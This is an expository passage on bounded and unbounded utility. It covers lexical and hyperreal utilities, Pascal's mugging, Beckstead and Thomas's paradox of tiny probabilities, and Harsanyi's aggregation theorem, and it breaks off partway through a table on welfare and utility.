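These lists can also describe more ordinary policies. Blume and colleagues report an example in which an investor first minimises her chance of bankruptcy and then maximises her expected wealth. Her first function gives bankruptcy 0 and every other outcome 1, and her second measures wealth.

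Nonstandard numbers, such as the hyperreals, can also represent infinite values. The hyperreals include infinite numbers that follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If H is an infinite hyperreal number, H/2 is also infinite but half as large, and H + 1 is 1 larger than H.

To compare the three methods, suppose there is a 1% chance that God exists. A believer's earthly life has utility 5 and an unbeliever's has utility 10. Written as lists, these are (0, 5) and (0, 10), and salvation is (1, 0).

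| Choice | Using ∞ | Using an ordered list | Using a nonstandard H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | (0.01, 4.95) | 0.01H + 4.95 |
| Toss a coin to decide | ∞ | (0.005, 7.475) | 0.005H + 7.475 |
| Do not believe | 10 | (0, 10) | 10 |

Both repairs rank believing above tossing the coin, and tossing the coin above not believing. They also give Pascal a valid argument, though perhaps not the one he wanted. Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* connects this with the idea that salvation is the best possible thing. With hyperreal utilities, H + 1 is greater than H, so the scale has room for something better than salvation, even if no such reward exists.

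Lehmann also uses nonstandard utilities, but compares them differently. For positive utilities, he counts x as larger than y only if x − y is more than an infinitesimal fraction of x. Half of H is still less than H, so the agent prefers certain salvation to a coin toss for it. But H + 1 and H count as equal, because 1 is an infinitesimal fraction of H + 1.

Lehmann's example is a lottery for a holiday in Hawaii. In one version the losers get nothing, and in another they get a free copy of their favourite magazine. He thinks a rational person could focus on the holiday and be indifferent between the two versions, even though she would like the magazine. Such indifference violates independence. Maggie would use the magazine to break the tie, but Lehmann's agent ignores it as long as she has some chance of the holiday.

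The zero point also matters under the method in Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, because adding the same number to every utility can change the ranking. For example, utilities of 1 and 2 count as different, but adding an infinite number H to both makes them count as equal. Lehmann notes that people treat gains and losses differently, but leaves open whether his theory explains this. An agent with hyperreal utilities can avoid these consequences, and satisfy independence, by comparing the utilities in the usual way.

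### How much infinite value is consistent

The St. Petersburg lottery was a problem because it was better than each of its prizes, which conflicts with Countable Independence, the version of the independence axiom that covers infinite mixtures. Russell and Isaacs show exactly which preferences avoid the conflict.

Much as in Christiano's proof, Y is at least twice as good as X, relative to some baseline, if a 50% chance of Y and a 50% chance of the baseline is at least as good as X for certain. Russell and Isaacs's condition, Limitedness, rules out any infinite sequence of lotteries X₁, X₂, X₃, … that starts with one better than the baseline and in which each is at least twice as good as the one before.

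Countable Independence implies Limitedness. Suppose there were a sequence X₁, X₂, X₃, … of the kind Limitedness rules out, and let L be the lottery that gives X₁ with probability 1/2, X₂ with probability 1/4, X₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.

1. X₄ is at least twice as good as X₃, and L gives it with probability 1/16. This part of L is therefore worth at least 1/8 as much as X₃.
2. X₅ is at least four times as good as X₃, and L gives it with probability 1/32. This part is also worth at least 1/8 as much as X₃, and the same is true of X₆, X₇ and every later part.
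3. The eight parts from X₄ to X₁₁ are together worth at least as much as X₃. The other parts of L are all better than the baseline, so L is better than X₃.
4. The same argument shows that L is better than every lottery in the sequence. As with Lin's ticket, Countable Independence then makes L better than itself.

Maggie's preferences satisfy Limitedness even though she values the aquarium infinitely more than the park. Suppose the baseline is staying at home and she starts with a 1% chance of the park. She can double this chance six times, to 64%. She can then move to a one-in-a-million chance of the aquarium, which is infinitely better, and double that 19 times. A 20th doubling would take it above 100%. She can make the sequence longer by starting with smaller chances, but it always ends.

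A single jump to something infinitely better causes no problem, but an endless series of such jumps does. If the zoo were infinitely better than the aquarium, a safari infinitely better than the zoo, and so on forever, each outcome would be more than twice as good as the last.

The economist Robert Aumann argued that if utilities were unbounded, then for any probability above zero, however small, there would be some prize so good that we should trade a long and happy life for a gamble that gives us the prize with that probability and death otherwise. He found this unreasonable. Lehmann agrees but says that it doesn't count against infinite utility, because a long and happy life could itself have infinite utility, with nothing better than it.

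Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proved that preferences over all countable lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and Countable Independence if and only if we can represent them by giving each outcome an ordered list of numbers between −1 and 1. To compare two lotteries, we compare the expected values of their first entries, then of their second entries if the first are equal, and so on. The lists can be infinitely long, and some preferences require lists that continue after infinitely many entries.

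The St. Petersburg lottery gives us a reason to accept bounds, but we also need continuity to show that one bounded function is enough. Russell therefore calls the demand for bounded real utilities an "overreaction" to the lottery.

The bound applies to every entry in the list, so allowing infinite values doesn't accommodate someone who values each additional unit of an ordinary good equally. Suppose Maggie could also win any number of trips to the park and valued each trip equally. With no aquarium on offer, she would prefer a St. Petersburg lottery with park trips as prizes to any prize it could give, just as Lin does with money. Russell concludes that Countable Independence would protect rational people from the St. Petersburg problem but not from Pascal's Wager.

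The theorem also has an odd asymmetry. It allows a person to care infinitely more about each day's happiness than the next day's, forever, but not infinitely more about each day's than the previous day's. Whenever two lists differ, there must be a first entry where they differ, which decides between them. If later days took priority, there might be no last day on which two futures differed, and so no day to decide between them. Russell and Isaacs admit that nobody would have found this rule intuitive in advance.

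They also have doubts about Countable Independence itself. Suppose that, for any probability above 0, Methuselah would take that chance of living longer over a sure $1 if it offered enough extra years. This seems reasonable to them. But unless he values some finite extension infinitely more than a dollar, he violates Limitedness, so allowing infinite values doesn't make his preferences consistent with the axiom.

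### Goods that almost never matter

The main objection to lexical preferences is that the lesser good almost never affects a decision. Maggie prefers (0.5000001, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so she gives up a 50% chance of the park to raise her chance of the aquarium by one in ten million. Most pairs of real options differ at least slightly in their chance of the more important good, so the park would matter only in exact ties.

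If we apply the same rule to lives and headaches, a drug that cured a billion headaches but raised one person's risk of death by one in 10²⁰ would be unacceptable. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, a summary of a 2010 paper by the philosopher Michael Huemer, uses the problem of risk to reject all theories on which one kind of reason is infinitely more important than another.

The post *VNM expected utility theory* describes someone who values immortality infinitely more than the colour of her socks. When choosing between red and green socks, she should keep thinking about which colour might slightly raise her chance of immortality. She should choose by colour preference only if she runs out of time without finding a difference. The post concludes that lexical utilities rarely lead to different choices from ordinary ones. A utility function that assigns 1 to the aquarium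 and 0 to the park and home matches Maggie's choices except when two options give exactly the same chance of the aquarium. In that case, the function ranks them equally.

A defender can reply that this is what an infinite preference means, and that Maggie's choices are consistent even if most people wouldn't make them. That answers the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help someone who thinks lives have priority over headaches and still wants to take a painkiller. Other defenders therefore try to let ordinary goods affect choices too.

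Smith proposes ignoring sufficiently small risks. A one-in-10²⁰ chance of death would then count as no chance, and the choice could depend on the headaches. But small risks add up. Suppose Maggie ignored any difference in her chance of the aquarium below one in a million. She could then accept half a million trades, each of which improved her chance of the park and lowered her chance of the aquarium by slightly less than one in a million. She would end up losing almost half of her chance of the aquarium without ever thinking she was giving up any of it. Smith recognises that ignoring small risks could make the whole theory collapse. He suggests deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, not how improbable.

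In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that ordinary expected utility theory can answer the critics. One way is to use bounded values. Suppose the first headache has a utility of −1, the second adds −1/2, the third −1/4, and so on, so that the total stays above −2 however many headaches there are. If a death has a utility of −2,000,000, it is worse than any number of headaches. But a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected utility of −0.002, so preventing even one headache is worth that risk. Smith objects that this gives different weight to different people's wellbeing, since the hundredth person's headache counts for almost nothing.

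In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) proposes a two-stage rule. We first reject any act that does too badly on duty, taking account of the probabilities, and then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. We can then choose between the acts that pass the first stage on the basis of the lesser good, even if some do slightly better on duty.

These three proposals keep the priority of lives over headaches when the results are certain, but give up Maggie's rule for lotteries. In the bounded version, nothing is infinitely better than anything else. Someone who finds the priority of lives obvious can therefore avoid infinite values if she accepts some trade-offs between headaches and small risks of death.

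### Preferences with gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility theory lists four major challenges to the theory, including infinite value, risk aversion, and goods that cannot readily be compared.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane is an electrician who has never thought much about whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut, and she has no preference between them. She prefers being a singer with a $100 bonus to being a singer without one, but she doesn't prefer being a singer with the bonus to being an astronaut. This means she isn't indifferent between the two careers, because if she were, the bonus would be enough to make her prefer being a singer.

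No single utility function can represent this, because the bonus breaks the tie if we give the two careers the same number, and giving them different numbers creates a preference that Jane doesn't have. We can instead use a set of utility functions and say that she prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility.

| Option | First function | Second function |
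|---|---|---|
| Singer | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Singer with $100 bonus | 0.401 | 0.601 |
| Astronaut | 0.600 | 0.400 |

Both functions assign a higher value to a career with the bonus than to the same career without it, but they rank the careers differently whether or not the bonus is included. Each function can be bounded, so gaps in a person's preferences are compatible with bounded utility, but representing them takes more than one function.

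*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* uses a different approach to missing preferences, which Aumann developed in 1962. This approach represents the agent with a single function that agrees with all her strict preferences. The function also ranks options that she can't compare, so we can't tell from the numbers which options those are.

A person with gaps in her preferences needs a rule for what to do when her utility functions disagree. If the rule lets Jane choose either option, she could swap the singer's job with the bonus for the astronaut's job, and then swap that for the singer's job without the bonus. She would be $100 worse off, though neither swap went against her preferences. She can avoid this by remembering what she has already given up, but then her choices depend on her past options as well as her current ones.

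### The Allais preferences

Maurice Allais's example challenges independence. Someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, and the agent chooses between lotteries A and B, and separately between C and D. The table gives the prizes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
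| B | $500 million | $0 | $100 million |
| C | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| D | $500 million | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because they don't want to risk a certain fortune. They also prefer D to C, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance seem almost the same and D's prize is much larger. But the two choices differ only in the prize on tickets 12 to 100. Within each pair, those tickets give the same prize, so by independence they should not affect which option a person prefers.

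Let $0 have utility 0, $500 million have utility 1 and $100 million have utility y. Preferring A to B requires 0.11y > 0.10, so y > 10/11. Preferring D to C requires y < 10/11. No utility function, bounded or unbounded, can satisfy both conditions.

Savage thought these preferences were irrational. Another response is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Someone who gets nothing on ticket 11 after choosing B gave up a guaranteed $100 million, so she may feel worse than someone who gets nothing from D. If y is 0.8 and this disappointing $0 has a utility of −2, A and D both have higher expected utility than their alternatives.

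The philosopher John Broome points out that if we can always redescribe the outcomes, the axioms no longer rule anything out. He would count two outcomes as different only if the difference justifies preferring one to the other. Disappointment may justify such a preference, but then the example no longer violates independence.

Lara Buchak accepts the preferences as rational and changes the formula. In her theory, a lottery's value is the utility of its worst prize plus a weighted sum of the steps up in utility to each better prize. The weight on each step depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If y is 0.8 and a cautious agent uses the square of the chance as her weight, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.99² × 0.8 + 0.1² × 0.2, or about 0.786. C is worth 0.11² × 0.8, or 0.00968, and D is worth 0.01. This agent therefore prefers A to B and D to C.

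Buchak's agent can still give every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, but predicting her choices also requires knowing her attitude to risk. The argument from Countable Independence doesn't show that her utilities must be bounded, because she already rejects independence for finite lotteries. Russell and Isaacs say their argument isn't aimed at agents like her.

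## What a bound implies for very large stakes and very small probabilities

A bounded and an unbounded utility function can agree on almost every ordinary decision. They part over very small chances of something enormous.

### Pascal's mugging

In the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation for huge numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if paying him makes the deaths even slightly less likely, the number of lives outweighs everything else in the calculation. Lowering the probability as the threat grows doesn't easily help, because 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, so a theory that favours simple hypotheses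 can't make the threat's probability small enough.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A stranger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the stranger has magic powers and will keep his word.

Suppose the price is $5, which is worth one happy day to the agent. If her utility is the number of happy days she lives, the promise is worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days on average, so she should pay.

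Now suppose n happy days have utility n/(n + 20,000), which never reaches 1, and she expects to live another 20,000 days. Her utility is 0.5, and giving up one day lowers it by about 0.0000125. No promise can raise it by more than 0.5, so a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the stranger delivers adds at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to her expected utility. She therefore refuses, however much the stranger promises.

In general, let u be her present utility, c the utility she loses by giving up $5, and p the very small probability that the stranger delivers if she pays. Because the bound is 1, her utility can rise by at most 1 − u, so she refuses to pay, whatever he promises, if c > p(1 − u).

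A bounded function doesn't guarantee this condition. Suppose n happy days have utility n/(n + 10²⁰). This function also stays below 1, but it is almost a straight line over any normal lifespan, so each day adds only about 10⁻²⁰.

| Utility of n happy days | Loss from paying $5 | Expected gain from the promise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 100 | Pay |
| n/(n + 20,000) | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Refuse |
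| n/(n + 10²⁰) | 10⁻²⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁸ | Pay |

The third agent has a limit too, but she would refuse all promises only if their probability were below about 10⁻²⁰.

If the stranger makes a threat, the distance to the lower bound limits how much the agent can lose. An agent near the top of her scale has little to gain from any promise but could lose almost the whole scale, and $5 may matter very little to her. If $5 is worth 10⁻²⁰ of the scale, a sufficiently terrible threat with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is enough to make her pay.

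### Trading probability for size

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach the same kind of gamble through a series of trades that each look attractive, which makes it harder to dismiss than an offer from a stranger with magic powers. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1%.

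| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Someone who accepts all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking gambles implies at least one of three unattractive conclusions.

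- Recklessness: for any sure prize and any probability above 0, however tiny, there is some larger finite prize that is better to have with that tiny probability.
- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

An agent who maximises expected utility is reckless if her utilities have no upper limit and timid if they have one. A timid agent must therefore refuse one of the devil's trades. She will refuse by the time her ticket's prize is worth 99.9% of the most that any number of years could be worth to her, because a larger prize can't then make up for the 0.1% reduction in her chance of winning. If n extra years have utility n/(n + 20), she makes five trades and stops with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. If they have utility n/(n +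 10²⁰), she makes 23 trades and stops with a 97.7% chance of 10²³ years.

Some agents with unbounded utilities also refuse these particular trades. If utility rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in the number of years, the thousandth trade raises the prize's utility only from 999 to 1,000, which just makes up for the lower probability, and later trades aren't worth making. But the devil can tempt this agent with faster-growing prizes.

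Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* describes a series of gambles that starts with an 80% chance of living 10 to the power of 10 billion years and a 20% chance of dying within an hour. For a penny, you can replace L years with 10 to the power L years, while your chance of survival falls from 80% to 79.99992%. Even for someone who values only the logarithm of her lifespan, the value of the prize rises from 10 billion to 10 to the power of 10 billion. Further offers of the same kind are free. After about 2.3 billion of them, you have a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of an unimaginably long life. If you then pay another penny to get the original gamble back, you have spent two cents to end up with the gamble you started with.

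Yudkowsky credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who used it against unbounded utilities. The sequence of offers makes the conclusion harder to resist, because anyone who rejects the final gamble must reject a particular step along the way. A commenter suggests picking that step arbitrarily, since our motives aren't coherent enough to determine it. A bounded utility function does determine where to stop, but an agent who uses one has to accept what it implies about the prizes. If she refuses the first offer because her utility is bounded, she must think that living 10^(10 billion) years is already almost as good as any finite life could be. Yudkowsky found that hard to believe, and said the dilemma confused him.

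Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent can be timid even when she will probably get nothing, so she can't always defend her timidity by saying that she already has something wonderful and doesn't want to risk it. In their example, she starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Each step multiplies the number saved by ten in the same 99% of winning cases and reduces it by one in the other 1%. After 1,000 steps, she has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. Every step looks like an improvement, but she prefers the original gamble to the final one if saving 1,000 lives is worth more than 99% of the most that saving lives could be worth to her. If so, she must at some step refuse to multiply the number saved by ten because of one life in a case that is 99 times less likely. With a higher bound, the same thing happens for a larger starting number.

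Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinite prizes, in addition to the conflicts that the St. Petersburg lottery produces. A reckless agent who prefers an infinite prize to every finite one will give up any sure finite prize for any chance of the infinite one, however small. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly all its resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. The civilisation is almost certain that no such way exists, but it would stop looking only if it became completely certain.

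They also acknowledge, like Russell and Isaacs, that our intuitions about enormous prizes may be unreliable. In practice, we would also suspect a trick if anyone offered us such prizes. But these doubts apply equally to the intuition that each of the devil's trades is a good deal.

### Gains and losses near the bound

A bounded agent cares very little about further gains once her utility is near its upper bound. In a case from Beckstead and Thomas, she chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If n years of happy life have utility n/(n + 20), the extra years on heads add only two billionths to her utility. She must choose the first gamble if the extra second of misery lowers her utility by more than that.

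The lower bound has harsher effects. Suppose n years of torture have utility −n/(n + 1), and compare two prospects:

- 1,000 years of torture for certain, with a utility of about −0.999
- a 99.8% chance of a billion years of torture, and otherwise none, with a utility of about −0.998

The agent prefers the second option, accepting torture that lasts a million times longer in all the other cases for a 0.2% chance of escape. Her preference would be the same if the billion years became a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially hard to accept, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

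Moving the lower bound further away only changes the durations at which this happens. An agent could instead have a utility function that is bounded above and unbounded below, but she would then have no protection against threats and would face the St. Petersburg problem for losses.

### The Egyptology objection

If an agent cares about the total value in the world, how much a further gain matters to her may depend on how much value there has already been. Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) argues that people who reject reckless gambles must let their rankings depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

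For example, suppose her utility is T/(T + 10), where T is the total value in all of history. She can fund a project that is certain to add 10, or one that has a 50% chance of adding 30 and otherwise adds nothing. For simplicity, suppose the only other source of value is ancient Egypt.

| Value in ancient Egypt | Utility with the safe project | Expected utility with the risky project | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
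| 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 | Safe |
| 100 | 0.917 | 0.919 | Risky |

Neither project has any effect on the Egyptians, but she needs to know how well their lives went before she can choose.

The two projects in this example are fairly close, but Beckstead and Thomas describe a kind of case in which the options are not close. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy contains 10¹⁴ happy lives, which we can't affect. Option C creates 10²⁶ happy lives here if those distant lives exist. Option B has a one-in-four-trillion chance of creating 10¹⁴ happy lives here, and does so only if the distant galaxy is empty. C creates a trillion times as many lives as B, with two trillion times the probability.

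If each life adds 1 to T, the distant lives alone bring the agent's utility to within 10⁻¹³ of the bound. C can therefore add at most 0.5 × 10⁻¹³ to her expected utility. B adds about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, so she should choose B.

A different bounded utility function, 1 − e^(−T/10), avoids the problem in the Egyptian example. Adding 100 to past value shrinks the utility gain from every possible result by the same factor, so the ranking of projects doesn't change. But this function has no lower bound if T can be arbitrarily negative. Among functions that always increase with T, only straight lines and exponentials make every ranking independent of a fixed amount of past value, and each of these is unbounded in at least one direction. The exponential function also fails in the galaxy case, because what we achieve there depends on whether the distant lives exist.

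Someone who doesn't care about the total can avoid the objection. The axioms don't require her to care about ancient Egypt, and if its history doesn't affect her preferences, it doesn't affect her utilities. The objection is much stronger against an impartial moral theory that counts good lives equally wherever and whenever people live them. A version of it also applies to a person who cares about her total happiness over her life. Whether she should take a risk at 60 could depend on how happy she was as a small child, even if she can't remember.

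Remote events can also matter under unbounded utilities, since even a tiny chance of a St. Petersburg lottery in a distant galaxy can give all of an agent's options infinite expected utility. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant places and a related argument of Wilkinson's. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* responds to objections from Russell and Goodsell, and maintains that the premises of the Egyptology argument can still be defended.

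The same dependence on the past can make a bounded agent choose a benefit that is very unlikely to occur. In another case from Beckstead and Thomas, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but they can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide the horrors of its time. They can either give a small benefit to everyone alive if the records are true, or give it to only a few people if the records are false.

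Suppose T is a million if the records are true and 10 if they are false, and the chance that they are false is one in a million. With utility T/(T + 10), a small benefit adds about 2.5 billion times as much utility if the records are false. Weighted by probability, it still counts about 2,500 times as much. A policy that helps one person in a thousand only if the records are false is therefore better than one that helps everyone only if they are true. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues more generally that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions in favor of turning down tiny chances of vast value.

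### Where the bound lies

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* asks how anyone with bounded utilities would find the bound. If it is low enough to matter in practice, it looks like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for 2,000 birds as for 20,000. If it is astronomically high, the agent behaves as if she had no bound. The post's author replies that the bound is above what he hopes humanity will achieve, but not wildly above it, and that the idea isn't meant to guide everyday decisions.

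If a utility function represents an agent's own preferences, her choices between gambles can determine where its bound lies. Suppose she would refuse to pay $5 for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of anything at all, but at any higher chance would pay it for a large enough prize. The distance from her present position to the bound is then 10¹⁶ times the value of $5 to her. Asking why that distance isn't larger is like asking why her preferences aren't different.

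She may not know her answer to such a question, though, and some answers conflict with her other choices. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that people don't treat voting as a mugging, although one vote is very unlikely to change the result. If voting takes an hour and has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding the election, someone who votes for the sake of the result must value it at least 10 million times as much as the hour. Her bound must be high enough to allow that ratio. The same reasoning applies to any precaution she takes against an unlikely disaster.

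The main argument for a bound is still the introspective one in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, that improvements to an imagined world seem to matter less and less. One commenter finds this the most persuasive part of the post but wonders whether it merely reflects how quickly people get used to pleasure. He also thinks it may overlook ways things could keep getting worse.

We can tell by introspection that utility gains taper off over the range of outcomes we can imagine. We can't easily tell whether the function levels off at a bound or keeps rising very slowly without one, like a logarithm, because the two look alike over that range.

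An agent near her upper bound may enjoy every day as much as ever, but she will risk almost nothing she has for a chance of more. Another commenter on the post confuses utility with enjoyment in worrying that someone approaching the maximum would care less and less about each new thing until she cared about nothing.

Someone who is unsure whether value has a limit might be 99.9999% confident in a bounded theory of value and give the remaining weight to an unbounded one. If she adds the two utility functions in those proportions, the sum is unbounded, because a millionth of an unbounded function is still unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas show that she can't avoid this by choosing other positive weights, assuming that both theories and her own preferences rank gambles by expected utility and that she follows the theories whenever they agree. She can avoid it by acting only on the theory she finds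 most likely, but then she ignores the other theory even when the one she follows ranks two options equally.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Many people think the mugging is a problem because of the tiny probability rather than the size of the prize. In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. An agent who does this can value every happy day equally and still refuse to give the mugger her $5.

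*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests that gambles with very large stakes and very small probabilities may violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, perhaps that the agent gets enough chances for her luck to average out. If she accepted a deal with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of success every second for 80 years, her chance of winning even once would be about one in four million. This is a good objection to the claim that people should maximize expected utility because it pays off in the long run, but it doesn't affect von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument, which applies to a single choice.

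The simplest version of the rule for ignoring tiny probabilities gives different results depending on how we describe the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten years of happy life. The probability is large if we treat the ten years as one outcome. But if we distinguish every way those years could go, each has a tiny probability, and we ignore them all under the rule.

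Under the repaired rule, the agent ignores only the extreme ends of the range of results, except to break ties. She adds up the chances of doing at least as well as a given prize, and ignores the prize if the total is too small. This solves the problem of description, but she chooses strangely near the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, she treats a slightly smaller chance of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives as no better than a slightly larger chance of creating a single happy life.

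An agent who ignores probabilities below some threshold is as willing to gamble above it as an agent who ignores none. Suppose she values every year of life equally and ignores chances below one in a million. An agent with a bounded utility function could stop after five of the devil's trades, but she accepts the first 13,808, which leaves her with about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the night.

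An agent who ignores small probabilities violates independence, so she can lose money for certain. Suppose she again ignores chances below one in a million and prefers a one-in-1,000 chance of an enormous prize to a sure $100.

1. She holds a ticket with a one-in-10,000 chance of entering her in the draw for the enormous prize. Her overall chance of the prize is one in 10 million, so she treats the ticket as worthless.
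2. A seller offers to replace it with a ticket that has a one-in-10,000 chance of paying $100. She doesn't ignore that chance, and pays half a cent for the swap.
3. If the new ticket wins, the seller offers to exchange the $100 for entry in the draw, for another small fee. Her chance of the prize is now one in 1,000, so she accepts.

If the ticket loses, she has paid half a cent for nothing. If it wins, she has paid twice to get back to the draw her first ticket would have given her. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny probabilities of vast value*, considers a money pump based on independence a difficult challenge for people who want to ignore small probabilities. The agent could avoid the pump by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, but she would have to turn down the draw just when she prefers it.

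An agent with a bounded utility function gives every probability its full weight, so her preference between the draw and the $100 is the same before and after the first ticket wins.

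## Giving everyone's utilities the same range

A utility function represents what one person would choose. Preference utilitarians have to decide between people whose preferences conflict, so they need to compare one person's gain with another's loss. A separate utility function for each person isn't enough to make that comparison.

### Multiplying one person's numbers

Suppose Ana and Ben are going on holiday together and must choose between the beach and the mountains.

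| | Beach | Mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 3 | 1 |
| Ben's utility | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |
| Ben's utility multiplied by 100 | 200 | 300 |
| New total | 203 | 301 |

The first total favours the beach and the second favours the mountains, yet Ben prefers the mountains in both cases and would make the same choice between any two gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves each person's unit arbitrary, so we can make the sum favour either option by choosing the units.

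Watching Ben make more choices wouldn't help, because everything he chose would fit both sets of numbers. List's *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002) sets out which comparisons between people still hold after a change of scale. If we can rescale each person's utilities separately, we can't say whether Ana is better off at the beach than Ben is, or whether she gains more from going there than he loses. If we have to multiply everyone's utilities by the same number but can add a different constant to each person's, we can still compare gains and losses. A utilitarian needs only those comparisons when the choice doesn't affect who exists, since adding 50 to all of Ben's utilities raises the total for each option by 50.

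So the problem is to find a common unit. List thinks evidence can't determine one, but that we can still have good reasons for choosing one. He compares this with translation. According to the philosopher W. V. Quine, incompatible translations of a language can fit everything its speakers do, and List adds that long-standing conventions settle which one we use. For utility, List suggests that we could give moral significance to certain states of affairs, or assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable.

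### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to justify adding people's utilities. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state it for a finite number of outcomes. The theorem has three main conditions.

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, which we can think of as an impartial observer's, satisfies them too.
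- Ex ante Pareto: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall. If someone also strictly prefers it, it is better overall.

Karni and Weymark also assume that people's preferences differ enough. For each person, there must be two lotteries that she does not find equally good but everyone else does. The theorem is that the overall ranking then has a utility function of the form

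U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utility functions, the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive, and c is a constant.

To see why, suppose two lotteries give each person the same expected utility. By the third condition, they are equally good overall, so a lottery's overall value depends only on each person's expected utility. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries would give her, and by the second condition the overall value must be halfway between their overall values. The same reasoning applies to unequal mixtures. Only a weighted sum plus a constant always behaves this way, so the theorem excludes rules such as multiplying people's utilities together.

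The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With the utilities in the first two rows of the table, Ana gains 2 from going to the beach and Ben loses 1, so the beach is better overall if Ana's weight is more than half of Ben's. Any positive weights satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, including ones that favour the mountains.

We could remove the weights from the formula by first multiplying each person's utilities by their weight, but we would need to know the weights to do that. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism.

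The weights can even depend on what people want. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that an observer could give almost no weight to someone with "bad taste" or, to protect minorities, a very large weight to someone whose preferences are unlike everyone else's. Harsanyi's theorem allows both, because it applies to only one set of individual preferences at a time and doesn't restrict how the weights would change if those preferences were different.

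### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in 1976, which John Weymark later made more precise. They argued that even if we knew the weights, Harsanyi's theorem wouldn't show that we should add up people's welfare. The theorem is about von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which represent choices between gambles, and welfare might be a different quantity.

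Suppose we can measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, and that Ana and Ben are both cautious. Each has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility equal to the square root of their welfare, so each finds a sure welfare of 0.25 as good as an even chance of 0 or 1.

| Option | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
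| Second | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 |

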